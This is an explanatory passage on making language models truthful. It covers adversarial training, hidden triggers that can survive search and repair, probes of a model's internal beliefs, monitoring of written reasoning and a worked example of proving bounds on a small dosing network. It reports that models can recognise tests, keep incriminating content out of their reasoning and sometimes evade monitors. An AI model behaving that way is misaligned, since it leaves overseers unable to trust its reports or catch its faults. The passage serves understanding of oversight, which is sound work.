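Some questions fall outside the scope of any single system. Suppose a mother asks whether her son's antibiotic, which she normally keeps in the fridge, will survive their journey to Canada. The pharmacy system correctly reports that the antibiotic keeps for ten hours at room temperature, and the airline system correctly reports that the flight takes eight. But the journey takes thirteen hours from door to door, so a program that combines the two answers into "Yes, it will be fine" makes a false statement that neither system made.

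The combined system could report the two facts separately and leave the conclusion to her. Every statement would then be true, but she may make the same mistake. Developers could instead build and check a system for each combination of subjects, but 50 subjects form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. A single general model handles mixed questions much more naturally, so companies have a strong reason to prefer one.

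### Adversarial training

Evans and colleagues also discuss ways to make a general model itself more reliable, such as adversarial training. People or other AI systems search for situations in which the model is likely to state falsehoods, and developers train it to respond better in them. The search would focus on cases where the model's concept of truthfulness differs from actual truthfulness, so that it makes false statements it classifies as truthful. Automated searches could produce huge numbers of these cases.

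Searching for false answers and repairing them would probably make a model more truthful, and could also train it not to defend its mistakes. But it doesn't show how many failures are left. Suppose a model gives false answers to 1,000 particular wordings, and a search finds 990 of them, which are then repaired. The other ten are the ones that this kind of search is worst at finding. If the search then finds nothing, the model may have no faults left, or it may still have faults that the search can't detect. A deliberately hidden trigger could survive any number of rounds of search and repair.

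A model may also learn to recognise tests. OpenAI warned in a revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings. It advised readers to consider the results alongside the remaining failures, the model's awareness of being evaluated, and the limits of monitoring.

### Looking inside the model

A system is transparent if people understand its internal workings well enough to predict what it will do. Developers might then know how a model weighs evidence and selects what to state, in addition to how they trained it and how it behaved in tests. Evans and colleagues compare this to checking the axioms of a formal system instead of each theorem. They add that some forms of transparency may be very difficult to achieve with deep learning, the method behind today's language models.

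In an example of partial transparency, Yang and Jia trained a simple program, called a probe, to read a model's internal numbers and distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones in other sets of questions. The probe was poor at detecting which of the model's own answers were true but much better at predicting which ones the model would withdraw. They conclude that the probe detects what the model believes at that moment, which can conflict with the answer the model gives when asked separately.

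They then changed the internal numbers directly. Pushing a model towards disbelief made it withdraw more than 70% of its answers in a set that included both right and wrong ones. Pushing it towards belief almost eliminated withdrawals. This is good evidence that the internal signal helps cause withdrawals. It also suggests that many of the answers that looked undefended were sincere mistakes rather than attempts at concealment. But a monitor based on this signal would miss the mistakes that the model believes.

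Developers can also read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, but this is becoming less dependable. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning, was less likely to include incriminating information in it, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when asked to. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling its reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

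### Proofs about small networks

For a small enough network, an engineer can prove a property for every input. Take a network that receives a child's weight *w*, between 5 and 20 kg, and returns a dose in millilitres. It has two internal units, each of which outputs zero whenever its formula would give a negative number:

- h₁ = max(0, w − 5)
- h₂ = max(0, w − 15)
- dose = 2.5 + 0.5h₁ − 0.25h₂

There are infinitely many possible weights, but h₁ is always between 0 and 15 and h₂ between 0 and 5. The dose can therefore never exceed 2.5 + 0.5 × 15 − 0.25 × 0 = 10 ml.

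The real maximum is lower, because h₁ is 15 only when the child weighs 20 kg, and h₂ is then 5 rather than 0. The engineer can prove that the dose never exceeds 9 ml by treating body weights below and above 15 kg separately. In each range the dose changes linearly with weight, so its largest value is at one end. The maximum is 7.5 ml in the lower range, at 15 kg, and 8.75 ml in the upper range, at 20 kg.

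The exact method can require far more computation as a network grows, because each unit can be either zero or active. Two units have at most four combinations, but 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Verification programs avoid examining most of these combinations, and researchers have proved properties of networks used to advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, which have about 300 such units. Cruder methods that track only ranges can handle larger networks, but their limits usually become looser with each layer, just as the first limit of 10 ml was looser than the second.

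Language models have billions of parameters and run the whole network again for every token they write. Even if verification were much faster, researchers would still need to decide what to prove. "The dose never exceeds 9 ml" is an exact condition on one number, but open conversation has no such specification. Proving the weaker property would also require an exact definition of when a reply defends an earlier mistake. Researchers might be able to prove narrower conditions first, such as that a model never states two different limits for the same medicine in one conversation. That would be much less than truthfulness, but it would prevent the assistant from raising the limit to defend its earlier figure of ten teaspoons.
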